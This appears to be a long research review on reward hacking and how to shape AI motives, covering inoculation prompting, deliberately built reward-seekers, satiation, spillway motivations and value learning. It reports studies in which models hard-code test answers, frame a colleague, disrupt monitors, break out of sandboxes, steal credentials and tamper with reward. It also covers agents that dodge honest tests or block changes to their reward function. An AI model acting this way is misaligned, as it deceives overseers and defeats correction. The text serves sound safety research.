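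Several experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt worked only if it described the unwanted trait; a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the trait had no effect. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a model to favour answers that were both playful and brief. When a prompt asked for brevity during training, the finished model was almost as playful as after ordinary training but gained almost none of the brevity. The more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the more it tended to protect against it. A prompt that was too strong could push the trait below its original level.

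A model can still behave badly in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It became misaligned again under some harmless instructions, such as being a direct, honest assistant. They also trained models to take on Hitler's persona, using an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that prompt, but with it they nearly always did, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

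These experiments used supervised finetuning, in which a model copies example answers. Dubiński and colleagues think that reinforcement learning may be safer, because the model learns from answers it produced itself after reading the permission. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, 21.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions under the original inoculation prompt were misaligned if the examples came from another model, and 11.6 per cent if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. Including the reasoning behind each example answer cut the rate in a different model from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. Anthropic's results fit their view. Inoculation worked when the model read the permission while doing the tasks, but failed to prevent misalignment when the researchers added the permission to finished transcripts and trained on those.

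Inoculation prompts have not helped in every test with reinforcement learning, either. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on a small Olmo model, and the model framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with inoculation prompts. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence against the method, but they did not reproduce the large benefit that Anthropic found.

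Mallen supports inoculation but worries that it could encourage scheming, because it lets a model learn to score well while keeping its other aims, whether good or bad. He suggests also doing some training without the permission, on tasks where developers trust the grading, so that they do not rely entirely on the model behaving well once the permission is gone.

### Wanting the score or becoming a cheat

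There are two ways to explain why learning to cheat leads to other bad behaviour. The model may have learned to seek reward, even by doing harm. Or it may have learned from its training text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, so rewarding it for cheating makes it more like a bad character in general. Researchers can separate these explanations by checking whether the model still behaves badly when doing so earns no score.

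By this test, much of the evidence favours the association with bad character. Framing a colleague may give a model more influence, but no grader rewards it. Emergent misalignment also occurs in supervised finetuning, where there is no reward to seek. Tan and colleagues even produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

Jose and Stastny tried to break the association between reward hacking and misbehaviour before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it defended the idea in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment,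 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association.

A second experiment showed that documents could create a new association. Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When the model later learned to cheat, it judged actions that way more often in its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. No grader had rewarded those answers, so the model seems to have picked up a trait it had learned to associate with reward hackers. Hu, Wright and colleagues report a related preliminary result in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without showing examples, could raise or lower how often a model hacked.

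Inoculation may work because a model with permission to cheat avoids associating itself with bad characters. It may also work because the model learns to follow instructions and not to pursue reward for its own sake. Both would lead to less bad behaviour afterwards, so the success of inoculation does not show which explanation is right.

Hacker-Opus is the clearest case of the other explanation, reward-seeking. In simulated tests of hacking skills, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The earlier version, without this training, never carried out an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score, and it did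 harm where that could raise the score. This pattern fits reward-seeking, since a model with a generally bad character would probably have done harm elsewhere too.

Both processes therefore seem to be real. The results may differ because Hacker-Opus trained on 80 different environments, while the models in the two replications learned a few tricks on programming tasks. By Mallen's argument from simplicity, more varied training should favour a single general aim such as reward. No experiment has yet varied only the number of environments.

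The distinction matters for testing. A model with a generally bad character may reveal it in an ordinary conversation, but Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal alignment evaluations that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. To expose a model like this, testers have to give it a grader that it can satisfy by doing harm.

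## The case for building reward-seekers on purpose

Graders miss some cheating, so training will sometimes reward it and strengthen whatever motive produced it. Some researchers have asked whether developers should choose that motive in advance. A desire for reward is attractive partly because it may be easier to instil than good values. People can also steer an agent that wants reward by deciding what to reward. The agent may want too little to try to seize power, and developers can easily give it what it wants. These arguments mostly support using reward-seekers as a stopgap, or adding a limited desire for reward to an agent that also has good motives.

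### A button the agent wants pressed

Steven Byrnes works through the simplest version in *Reward button alignment* (2025). The developers connect a learning agent's reward function to a physical button. They press it a few times so that the agent comes to want it pressed again, then offer to do so if the agent writes an app, improves a solar cell or earns some money. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug. He has in mind agents that plan with a learned value function, as he believes brains do, rather than today's language models.

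The agent has to experience some presses of the reward button, just as a person has to take a drug, and not only hear about it, to become addicted. It should already understand the world well, and it must be able to see someone press the button, perhaps on a video feed. The developers should remove other sources of reward, such as curiosity, or make them much weaker than the button. They also need a record of keeping their promises.

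Byrnes thinks making an agent want the button pressed is far easier than instilling good values because of how a value function learns. It raises the value of whatever comes just before a reward, in proportion to how surprising the reward is. A button press is easy to notice and comes immediately before every reward, so it soon gains value. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the value of seeing someone press the button rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over the first three presses. Helpfulness looks different in every task and has no such single event, so learning could attach the value to something that often accompanies it, such as a pleased user.

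The agent also does not need millions of button presses, because it can plan how to get more reward. Similarly, someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book another table there and find a new bus route during roadworks.

A person can get a lot of work from such an agent without knowing how to supervise it. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives it an account with $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. After withdrawing the money, she waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other trickery. If the agent believes her and has no way to get at the button, it will try to make the money honestly.

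Beliefs about reward can steer language models too, as the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour on the promise task suggests.

Byrnes nevertheless calls the reward button a terrible plan. The agent cares about getting the button pressed, not about its owner's welfare, so it will do good work only while that is the easiest way to get it pressed. Once it can manipulate people or take the button, it has the motive Cohen and colleagues described for seizing its reward. Byrnes admits that an agent able to make $1 billion on its own may already have reached that point.

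Byrnes gives more thought to using the button as a stopgap. The developers could ask the agent for a better way to align AI and reward it if they like the answer. But they might reward a plan that is convincing but wrong, since human experts already disagree about which plans would work. They could set up a debate, in which one copy of the agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and the more convincing copy gets the reward. Both copies want control of the buttons, though, so they share an interest in subverting the debate. Byrnes expects them to find this easier than solving the alignment problem.

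*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a version in which the reward would be harder to steal. The agent would want secret strings of numbers, which people would create before building it and could destroy immediately if it rebelled. People would hand over one string at a time. The first would give the agent 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99 per cent of what remained, and so on.

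Suppose an agent that cooperates has a 1 per cent risk of permanently losing each string. Cooperation is then worth 0.99 of the maximum. Suppose also that rebellion carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string but secures all the later ones. If the next string accounts for 0.99 of the maximum and the later ones for 0.01, rebellion is worth 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98. The agent cooperates because the later strings are worth too little to justify the extra risk to the next one. Bostrom worried that the agent might not trust people to keep providing strings, which could make cooperation look riskier than rebellion. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI such exact preferences, and he thinks the strings are only slightly better than a button.

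Even the claim that a wish for the button is easy to instil has met with doubt. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. An intelligent agent might similarly treat its craving as foreign and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have other desires, and that his plan removes the agent's other desires first. This makes the agent easier to steer, but it also leaves nothing that could make the agent behave well when the button has no influence. (He also suspects that it would be a cruel way to treat an agent that could suffer.)

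### Limited wants

An agent that seeks reward only on its current episode has no reason to seek power that it could use only after the episode ends. If its reward arrives as soon as it finishes one programming task, it also has very little time to gain power. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks the danger depends largely on how long the agent believes its episode is. If it regards months of deployment as a single episode, taking control of its reward could become the best strategy. Developers who build reward-seekers on purpose can keep episodes short, but they can't be sure the agent will agree with them about when an episode ends.

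Developers could also try to make the agent care about even less. A technique called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval gives each action its own approval score, which favours agents that choose each action only for that action's own return. On real tasks, the developers could then set the approval scores to zero. Every action would have the same return, the final reward, so the agent's actions would work together and it would be as useful as before. But a single action can't do much towards a takeover, and the agent would have no reason to take risks with one action for the benefit of another.

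Mallen does not rely heavily on this. Once some of an agent's actions have taken control of the reward system, the agent gives up almost nothing by rewarding all the earlier actions that helped. Even a slight tendency to return favours might therefore be enough to sustain a plot. The technique may also fail to produce this kind of agent and instead teach a collection of narrower habits.

An agent with a short horizon can still do serious harm within an episode. Hacker-Opus, for example, attacked another company's systems in a simulation. Limited wants are also less reassuring if the agent has even a weak desire for long-term power. Mallen points out that such an agent might undermine its developers in ways that barely reduce its reward, so its desire for reward would give it little reason to hold back.

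### Honest tests

A schemer has to hide until it is strong enough to win, but a reward-seeker that cares only about the present episode may never get another chance at the reward available now, and it loses nothing it wants if people retrain it after the episode ends. Mallen therefore expects reward-seekers to reveal themselves at first, before developers have trained them to be careful.

In an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated computer, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. They can get further evidence by keeping a high-quality grader out of training and checking whether the model's work satisfies that grader too. Either method may reveal that something is wrong without showing that the model seeks reward in particular.

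The model has to believe the offer, though. Suppose it usually earns a reward of 0.6 from ordinary work. It expects a reward of 1 if the offer is genuine, but 0 if the developers are going to interrupt it and train against what it did. Taking the offer then has a higher expected reward only if the model thinks the offer is more than 60 per cent likely to be genuine. A reward-seeker that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance will decline and look well behaved.

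Models have good reason to be suspicious. As Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains, people routinely lie to AI systems during tests, and developers control much of what a model sees and believes. A model might suspect that someone has manipulated its judgement of the offer. Developers can build a reputation for honesty or train models to trust them, but Mallen warns that both may fail.

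*Making deals with AIs* describes an evaluation that made models a real offer of a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, with larger payments for more valuable information. The idea is that a misaligned model with little chance of escaping might prefer to take the money. Paying also helps show later models that such offers can be genuine.

Honest tests create a further danger when developers use the results to decide which models to keep. Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs produce a well-behaved model, 75 per cent produce a reward-seeker that takes the offer, and 5 per cent produce a misaligned model that declines it. If the developers discard every model that takes the offer and try again, the model they keep has a 5 in 25, or 20 per cent, chance of being misaligned. This is much better than the 80 per cent chance without the test, but all the remaining risk comes from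 models the test cannot detect.

Training a model directly against the test could be worse, because it can hide a reward-seeker that the test would have revealed. The model may learn that the test's offers are tricks, or training may favour an influence-seeker or a schemer that would never have taken them. Keeping the test out of training does not fully solve the problem, since other changes to training could teach a model to avoid notice in general.

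Mallen thinks competition makes it hard for companies to resist training away the warning signs of reward-seeking. If training keeps producing visible reward-seekers, a company's only other options are to deploy a model it knows is misaligned or fall behind. This gives developers a reason to tolerate a mild form of reward-seeking, because if they accept a model that wants a high score, they have less reason to punish it for showing that it does.

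### Granting the score in advance

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes a way to live with such a model. Mallen compares the wish for reward to hunger. Hunger is not a moral motive, but good people can have it, and it causes trouble mainly when people have to lie or steal to eat. A hungry dog may work harder for its trainer, but only when she can see what it is doing and controls all the food. A well-fed dog is more reliable when it is out of her sight or near a spilled bag of food. People who ask an AI for research they can't check are in a similar position to a trainer who can't see her dog.

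A small example shows how satiation could change an agent's choice. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to doing what the user intends and a weight of 3 to its score. It faces a programming task with a faulty test, so an honest solution fails and hard-coded answers pass. The value of each option is the sum of what it achieves on the two counts:

| | Honest attempt | Hard-coded answers |
|---|---|---|
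| The score depends on the tests | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| The agent gets full score either way | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Without satiation, the agent values cheating at 3 and honesty at 1, but when the developers guarantee the score, it values honesty at 4 and cheating at 3. The guaranteed score adds the same amount to both options, so only the user's intention can make a difference. The agent would still prefer honesty if it gave its score a weight of 300, as long as it fully believed the guarantee.

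If it has doubts, a stronger wish for the score makes satiation harder. Let w be the weight on the score and c the probability that the guarantee is genuine. The honest attempt is worth 1 + wc, while cheating is worth w whether or not the guarantee is genuine. Honesty wins only if

c > 1 − 1/w

The agent must be more than 67 per cent sure of the guarantee if the weight is 3, and about 97 per cent sure if the weight is 30.

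The guarantee can cover less than the full score. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* (2026) suggests promising a score of at least 0.99 and letting the remaining 0.01 depend on the work. In the example, an honest attempt that fails the tests is then worth 1 + 2.97 = 3.97, still more than the 3 from cheating. Developers could then keep training a satiated agent on checkable tasks without lying to it about its reward.

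A common objection is that a satiated agent will get lazy. Suppose that honest work can pass the tests but takes effort, which the agent values at −1.5. Before satiation, the work is worth 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent works. With a guaranteed score, the work is still worth 2.5 but giving up is worth 3, so the agent gives up. Mallen reports that readers of his draft disagreed sharply about how serious this problem would be. Some couldn't see why satiation would make the agent less useful at all, and others thought the problem would almost certainly ruin the plan. He thinks a little training could restore the effort, but it might also make the agent less content with what developers can easily provide.

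Satiation could also leave an agent driven mainly by a worse motive. Mallen's example is an agent whose motives are 90 per cent desires that take little to satisfy and 10 per cent a desire for power. Once developers satisfy the first group, the desire for power has much more influence over what the agent does. The agent would still not want to lose its guaranteed reward by getting caught, which limits the damage. But developers need some confidence that the remaining motives are mostly good, which is much harder to establish than whether a model likes high scores.

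They also have to find out what a model wants. Mallen proposes giving it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. The payment is large enough when the model finds the two about equally attractive. He tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, with a charity donation as the guaranteed payment. The model denied having such hidden preferences, and in one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation. In a summary of its reasoning, it said it was not "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". The denial may have been true, or the model may have been ashamed to admit the wish.

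### Why satiation does not stop a reflex

All these calculations assume that the agent cheats to get a score. A model that hard-codes answers by reflex does so because a problem looks difficult, whatever score it expects. If it hard-codes answers to 90 per cent of the problems that look difficult, it will still do so when promised full score. If reflexes cause 60 of every 100 cheats and the wish for score causes the other 40, satiation can prevent at most 40.

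This would be a serious limitation if nostalgebraist is right that most bad behaviour in everyday use is reflexive. Mallen expects some reward hacking to be fixed in this way. He adds that satiation would not help a model that has learned to believe users want whatever earns reward, since the model would think it was doing its job.

Experiments also suggest that limiting how much an agent wants does not guarantee good behaviour. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents on tasks in simple grid worlds, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Each agent had three artificial needs, which all started at a level of 0.5, and got extra reward for reducing them. The total drive was the sum of the squares of these levels. It started at 0.75, so an agent could never collect more than that in extra reward.

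Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs at once. In the locked-door task, agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs without this action but in only 2 of 80 with it. On every layout Metoyer checked, the agents could have earned more reward by finishing the task than by abandoning it. The best policy was to use the reset once or twice and then finish, but the agents never learned to do this. When each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents succeeded in every run.

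These agents are very different from language models. Their reward was also part of training, whereas satiation would grant a score at deployment. The result matters more if developers try to train an agent while satiating it. Capping the gain from exploiting a reward limits how much an ideal planner can benefit, but it doesn't ensure that a real agent will learn the ideal plan.

### Spillway motivations

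If reflexes are the obstacle, developers could try to give a model a single wish for a high score before flawed training teaches it many separate tricks. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from April 2026, proposes this. A dam's spillway releases floodwater so that it does not damage the dam. A spillway motivation is a harmless wish to score well that is already prominent when reinforcement learning begins. Developers would hope that when the model cheats, training strengthens this wish rather than more dangerous motives. After training, they would satiate the wish.

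The proposed motive is a wish to score well on the current task by whatever standard the developers describe. It should have several traits:

- **Satiability:** The model is fully content with the maximum score, which developers can always grant.
- **Credulity:** It believes developers when they tell it how they are scoring its work or promise it a score.
- **Stability:** Its motives do not change during deployment unless developers change them.
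- **A short horizon:** It cares only about the present episode and would not sacrifice anything to raise the scores of other copies.
- **Loyalty to one scorer:** It does not care about rewards from anyone its developers have not approved.

The score the model seeks is the one the developers' rule would assign to its work, not the number stored in a computer. Redwood Research compares this to a student who is proud of earning a good grade even if her teacher writes down the wrong one. She gains nothing by altering the teacher's records, so a model with the same attitude would have no reason to overwrite its stored reward. It could still hard-code test answers if the developers' rule gave them full marks.

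Developers could instil the motive through synthetic document finetuning, examples of reasoning, or changes to the model's original training text. They could also describe it in the document that sets out how the model should behave. In its draft of such a passage, Redwood explains the dam analogy, compares the wish for score to hunger, and asks the model to reason openly about it. At deployment, a message would guarantee the model full score as long as it faithfully attempts its tasks. This condition discourages dangerous behaviour, but Redwood notes that granting the score only for harmless actions might lead the model to care about looking harmless.

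In training, a model that can't pass a faulty test should think that it wants the score, and then hard-code the answer. At deployment, it should recognise that it could hard-code the answer again, but that it will get the score either way. It should then try to write a proper program and tell the user if it fails. If the model's motive is openly accepted, it might also deceive itself less. Models that have to explain their cheating as obedience, like the ones Khursheed and colleagues trained, are hard to correct with instructions because they misdescribe what they are doing.

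Inoculation prompting also gives a model an acceptable reason to cheat during training, but puts that reason in the prompt. If the prompt always gives the same permission, the model may learn to ignore it, since cheating regardless of the prompt takes less effort. A motive the model already has might last longer. Redwood would use the two methods together.

### Whether good motives survive

Satiation only helps if the model has a better motive to act on. In the earlier example, the user's intention had a weight of 1. If training reduces this to 0, honesty and cheating are both worth 3 once the developers guarantee the score, and the model has no reason to prefer either. If the weight falls to 0.1, honesty is worth 3.1 and cheating 3, but the model could still prefer cheating if it saved a little effort.

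Redwood Research considers this a key uncertainty. A desire for a high score is enough to produce the best behaviour in training, so it may displace the good motives. Developers might then find it hard to restore them with more reinforcement learning, because the model would give good answers just to get a high score.

Redwood has a few reasons to hope that a model's good motives will survive training. Learning to cheat can strengthen other bad traits that a model associates with cheating. If developers can get the model to associate the spillway with good motives, training on flawed tasks might strengthen those motives too. Developers could also mix in training on examples of good behaviour. And good motives that a model acquired early may last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist later training and tend to return to habits from their original training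 on text. But Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues on instilling good behaviour in an extra stage before the final training. The effects often did not survive the final training or carry over to more realistic tests.

Redwood Research lists several other drawbacks. A model that knows about score-seeking may start to cheat earlier and more often, which could spoil its training and create the cheating reflexes the plan is supposed to prevent. Its good motives may be less likely to stop it from cheating, even at deployment, because it has learned that wanting a high score is acceptable. A spillway could also make inoculation prompting less effective, because training might strengthen the model's desire for a high score instead of its obedience to the prompt.

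The model may also associate its new skills with seeking a score. Once its score is guaranteed, it might stop thinking hard or retrying after a failure. Offering extra score for effort would restore its incentive to cheat. A model with one general goal may plan better in unfamiliar situations than one with a set of reflexes, so it could be a more capable schemer. Explaining all this to a model also draws its attention to its own training, which might make it more likely to resist changes. Redwood concludes that developers who are confident of producing an aligned model may be better off without a spillway.

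Developers could try to remove the reflexes by occasionally changing or even reversing how they score a task, and truthfully telling the model about the change. A model that acted on reflex would then lose reward, while one that paid attention to the scoring would do well. Redwood thinks this would take less training if most cheating already came from the spillway.

### The first spillway experiment

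*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, published in May 2026, reports a first experiment on the idea. In it, Llama 3.3 70B worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. The expected answer in that test was off by one, so a correct program would fail and get no reward. The prompt showed the model all the tests, so it could pass them by hard-coding the expected answers.

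First, they trained the model on 5.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a "score-drive" that its makers satisfy at deployment. They mixed these with 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. Another 139,000 tokens described two ways to cheat. They then gave the model a supervised warm-start, training it on example answers to 200 different problems with faulty tests. In each example, PRISM-4 said that an honest program would score 0 and that its score-drive was not satisfied, then chose to hard-code the answers.

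The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 problems, using a prompt that said the model was PRISM-4 and was not satiated. Finally, they gave it 10 new problems and told it that it was satiated. They compared it with models that had received inoculation prompts during reinforcement learning. Some of these prompts gave general permission to cheat, and a more specific one told the model to hard-code the test answers.

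| Method | Cheating on new problems at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway with the warm-start | About 10% |
| Spillway without the warm-start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Specific inoculation prompt | About 0% |

The model trained on the invented documents without the warm-start cheated as much when satiated as it did in training, so the documents alone did not work. With both steps, the spillway did much better than the general prompt, but the comparison is unequal because the spillway model had two extra stages of training before reinforcement learning and the models with inoculation prompts had none.

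The warm-start examples also showed hard-coding, the same cheat the model would use during reinforcement learning. In this respect the warm-start resembled the specific inoculation prompt, which did better. Developers who know in advance how a model will cheat can often detect and penalise that behaviour directly. A general prompt is useful when they don't know, and the experiment did not test whether a spillway would work in that case.

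Another possible explanation is that the warm-start left less for reinforcement learning to change. Before any reinforcement learning, the model cheated about 40 per cent of the time when unsatiated and almost never when satiated. On the logit scale, going from 40 to 99 per cent is an increase of 5.0, compared with 9.2 from 1 per cent. Less change in training could mean less change at test time, whether or not the model had learned the concept of satiation. The researchers found this pattern in many of their runs, but they also selected 6 out of 95 that went the other way, so this can't be the whole explanation.

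It is also unclear whether the model cheated less because it was satiated. It may have learned to cheat only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and so cheated less when that phrase was replaced. Commenters suggested testing this by replacing the phrases about satiation with unrelated labels. If a model that learned to cheat under one meaningless label also stopped under another, satiation would not be needed to explain the result. They also proposed changing only a few words between the training and test prompts, and giving the warm-start to a model that had never seen the documents.

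Another finding suggests that the model did not acquire the intended motive. When unsatiated, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full score and pleased the user. The researchers attribute this to the warm-start, which showed an unsatiated model only cheating, and suggest adding examples in which it can get the score honestly.

The experiment also had no useful skill to preserve, because every training problem was faulty. The researchers acknowledge that not training the model would have worked best. Llama did not even learn to cheat in this environment with an ordinary prompt. The test therefore shows that a warm-started model can keep some of its cheating out of deployment, but not whether a spillway can do this while the model learns useful skills.

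The warm-start could have harmful side effects. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on minor cheating later cheated in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The spillway experiment measured only cheating on programming problems, so it could not show whether the 200 examples had a similar effect.

### Later attempts to prepare models for flawed training

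Later work has tested parts of the spillway idea, with mostly discouraging results. Training Llama on Jose and Stastny's documents, which described reward hacking as acceptable, made it more misaligned after it learned to cheat. This experiment tested only the belief that cheating is acceptable, and not a desire for score or its satiation. Models trained on the documents also learned to cheat faster, a drawback Redwood had predicted, and in nearly every run they were cheating after 10 to 15 steps. An inoculation prompt with much the same message as the documents became unreliable on these models, although one might have expected the two to reinforce each other.

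Elliott Thornley proposes starting earlier, during pretraining, in *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*. He builds on Marks and colleagues' persona account. Suppose the characters a model could become include an evil AI with a weight of 19, which cheats when it can, and a good AI with a weight of 1, which cheats only on flawed tasks. An ordinary good AI never cheats. If training rewards cheating, the model has a 19 in 20, or 95 per cent, chance of becoming the evil character. If enough text about well-meaning cheats raises the good cheat's weight to 57, that chance falls to 19 in 76, or 25 per cent.

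Thornley would still train models not to cheat and would use the documents only as insurance. The calculation assumes that the documents raise only the weight of the good character. Jose and Stastny's result suggests that documents can also strengthen the link between cheating and bad character, although they added their documents after the model's original training, and Thornley would add his during that training.

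O'Brien, Young and colleagues had more success with a related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They invented a word and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about it. According to the documents, the word marks a mode in which AI systems may misbehave for research purposes, and the systems remain well behaved outside it. The researchers then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the word in its prompt, and tested it without the word.

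The documents reduced risky advice from 49 to 21 per cent, and broader misalignment from 41 to 17 per cent, compared with a model that saw the same prompts but had never learned what the word meant. The model trained on the documents also kept harmless traits from its training, such as writing in German. This is more encouraging for developers who hope to teach a model in advance how to interpret flawed training. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family.

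Prompts that resembled the ones from training also brought back some of the bad behaviour when the special word was absent. A spillway could have the same weakness, since the model has to cheat when told it is unsatiated and behave well when told, in a similar prompt, that it is satiated. Changing only a few words between the two prompts, as the commenters proposed, would test for this directly.

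## Agents that aim at something other than reward

Satiating an agent's wish for reward only helps if the agent has a better motive to fall back on. Researchers have proposed giving it one by changing either what the agent calculates when it plans or what training reinforces. With either approach, somebody still has to specify what the agent should aim at, and may get it wrong.

### Learning what people value

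Daniel Dewey objected in 2011 that an agent built to maximise reward has reward as its goal, even if its designers meant the reward to stand for something else. He argued that because people don't share that goal, a very capable agent would often work against them. He proposed instead a value learner, which starts out unsure what it should try to achieve and treats its experience as evidence about that. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists this among several proposals to let agents learn values as they develop, much as children do, because it is so difficult to write values directly into an agent.

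A value learner gives each action a this value:

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a possible history, a complete record of what the agent does and observes, and the first sum covers all such histories. U is a candidate utility function, which gives each history a number for how good it is, and the second sum covers all candidates. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the evidence in h.

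Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It makes good tea, worth 10 to someone who wants tea, but poor coffee, worth 4 to someone who wants coffee. The wrong drink is worth 0. Making tea without asking is worth 5 on average. Asking first is worth half of 10 plus half of 4, or 7, so the robot asks. Its calculation contains no reward signal, so it would gain nothing by seizing a reward button.

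But the robot might tamper with what it learns. If it takes whatever its owner says as the truth, it can talk her into saying "tea" and expect a value of 10 from making it. Armstrong calls this problem motivated value selection and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses a general remedy, which is to design the agent so that it expects to learn the same thing whatever it does. If the robot treats an answer it has coaxed out of its owner as no evidence, it still thinks tea and coffee equally likely. Coaxing her and then making tea is therefore worth only 5, which is less than asking her an honest question.

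Designers could build an agent that aims at something other than reward by having it treat people's instructions as evidence about a fixed set of wishes that it cannot alter. They could also have it work out what people would have taught it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, and aim at that. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, 2016) instead proposes restricting the agent's actions. The restriction is based on the agent's own beliefs, so nobody has to list the actions that count as taking over the reward.

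The weak point is the rule the agent uses to infer values from evidence. The agent never observes whether it has the right utility function, so it can't learn this rule from experience and designers have to supply it. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a faulty rule might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a good rule, the agent might interrogate people by force to get information.

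A good rule for inferring people's values from their behavior is hard to find because people don't always act in their own interests. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may be losing on purpose, and his moves fit both explanations. Armstrong argues that an agent cannot learn people's biases and values together without further assumptions, and that favoring simple explanations does not solve the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the more basic assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

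### Serving a person's reward or a person's desires

Even a perfect value learner would need to know which human values to learn. In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) points out that people have various kinds of desires and preferences, and that if their brains use reinforcement learning, they also have reward functions. An agent that serves people could try to satisfy their desires or to increase their reward. Butlin proposes testing any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

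Reward seems at first to be a fairly good aim for a person. Butlin takes a person's reward function to be an innate disposition to treat things such as food, some kinds of company and injury as good or bad for the purpose of learning. From this basis people learn to value everything else, including books and particular friends, so reward is in one sense their most fundamental value. A life high in reward would probably include good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and skill, since some psychologists think that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

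The brain generates its own reward signals, so on one interpretation, electrical stimulation could give someone a life of very high reward with almost nothing else in it. An agent that served human reward would have the same motive to tamper with its owner's brain that a reward-seeker has to tamper with its own grader. Butlin adds that people may have no reward function at all, or may have several, because the brain seems to use more than one system to learn values.

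Desires are a better target in this respect. A person can want real friends, not only the feeling of having them, so stimulation that produced only the feeling would not satisfy the desire. But desires can rest on false beliefs, and an agent can change them by persuasion, as the robot did when it talked its owner into tea. An agent that promotes desires therefore still needs safeguards to keep it from shaping those desires.

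### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another approach keeps the reward function but changes how the agent uses it. A standard reinforcement learner that plans ahead estimates how much reward it would receive in each possible future. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that estimates how its present reward function would score each future, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The two agents maximise different sums:

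Standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Present-function agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ is the settings of the reward function at that step. When the present-function agent chooses at step k, it uses the settings at that step, Θₖ, for every future step.

Suppose an agent has ten steps and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a task, or 10 in all. It could instead spend the first step rewriting its reward function to give 100 per step for doing nothing, then receive 900 over the remaining nine. The standard agent rewrites the function because 900 is more than 10. The present-function agent also predicts that rewriting would yield 900, but it does the task because its present function gives 0 to a future in which nobody does the task.

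An agent like this may resist correction, though. Suppose the designers plan to replace the reward function after step five with one that has the agent do something else. The agent would then earn only 5 by its present function. If it can spend one step blocking the change, it will earn 9, so it blocks the change. Everitt and colleagues show that designers can avoid this by making the agent plan as if it would keep serving its present function whatever happens. It then expects 10 from carrying on and 9 from blocking, so it has no reason to interfere.

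They illustrate the difference in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects the function. The standard agent changes the settings itself so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. The agent that plans for the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores the coming correction makes no effort to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

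A drawback of that indifference is that the agent will not protect its reward function from accidents either. The agent is also indifferent only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

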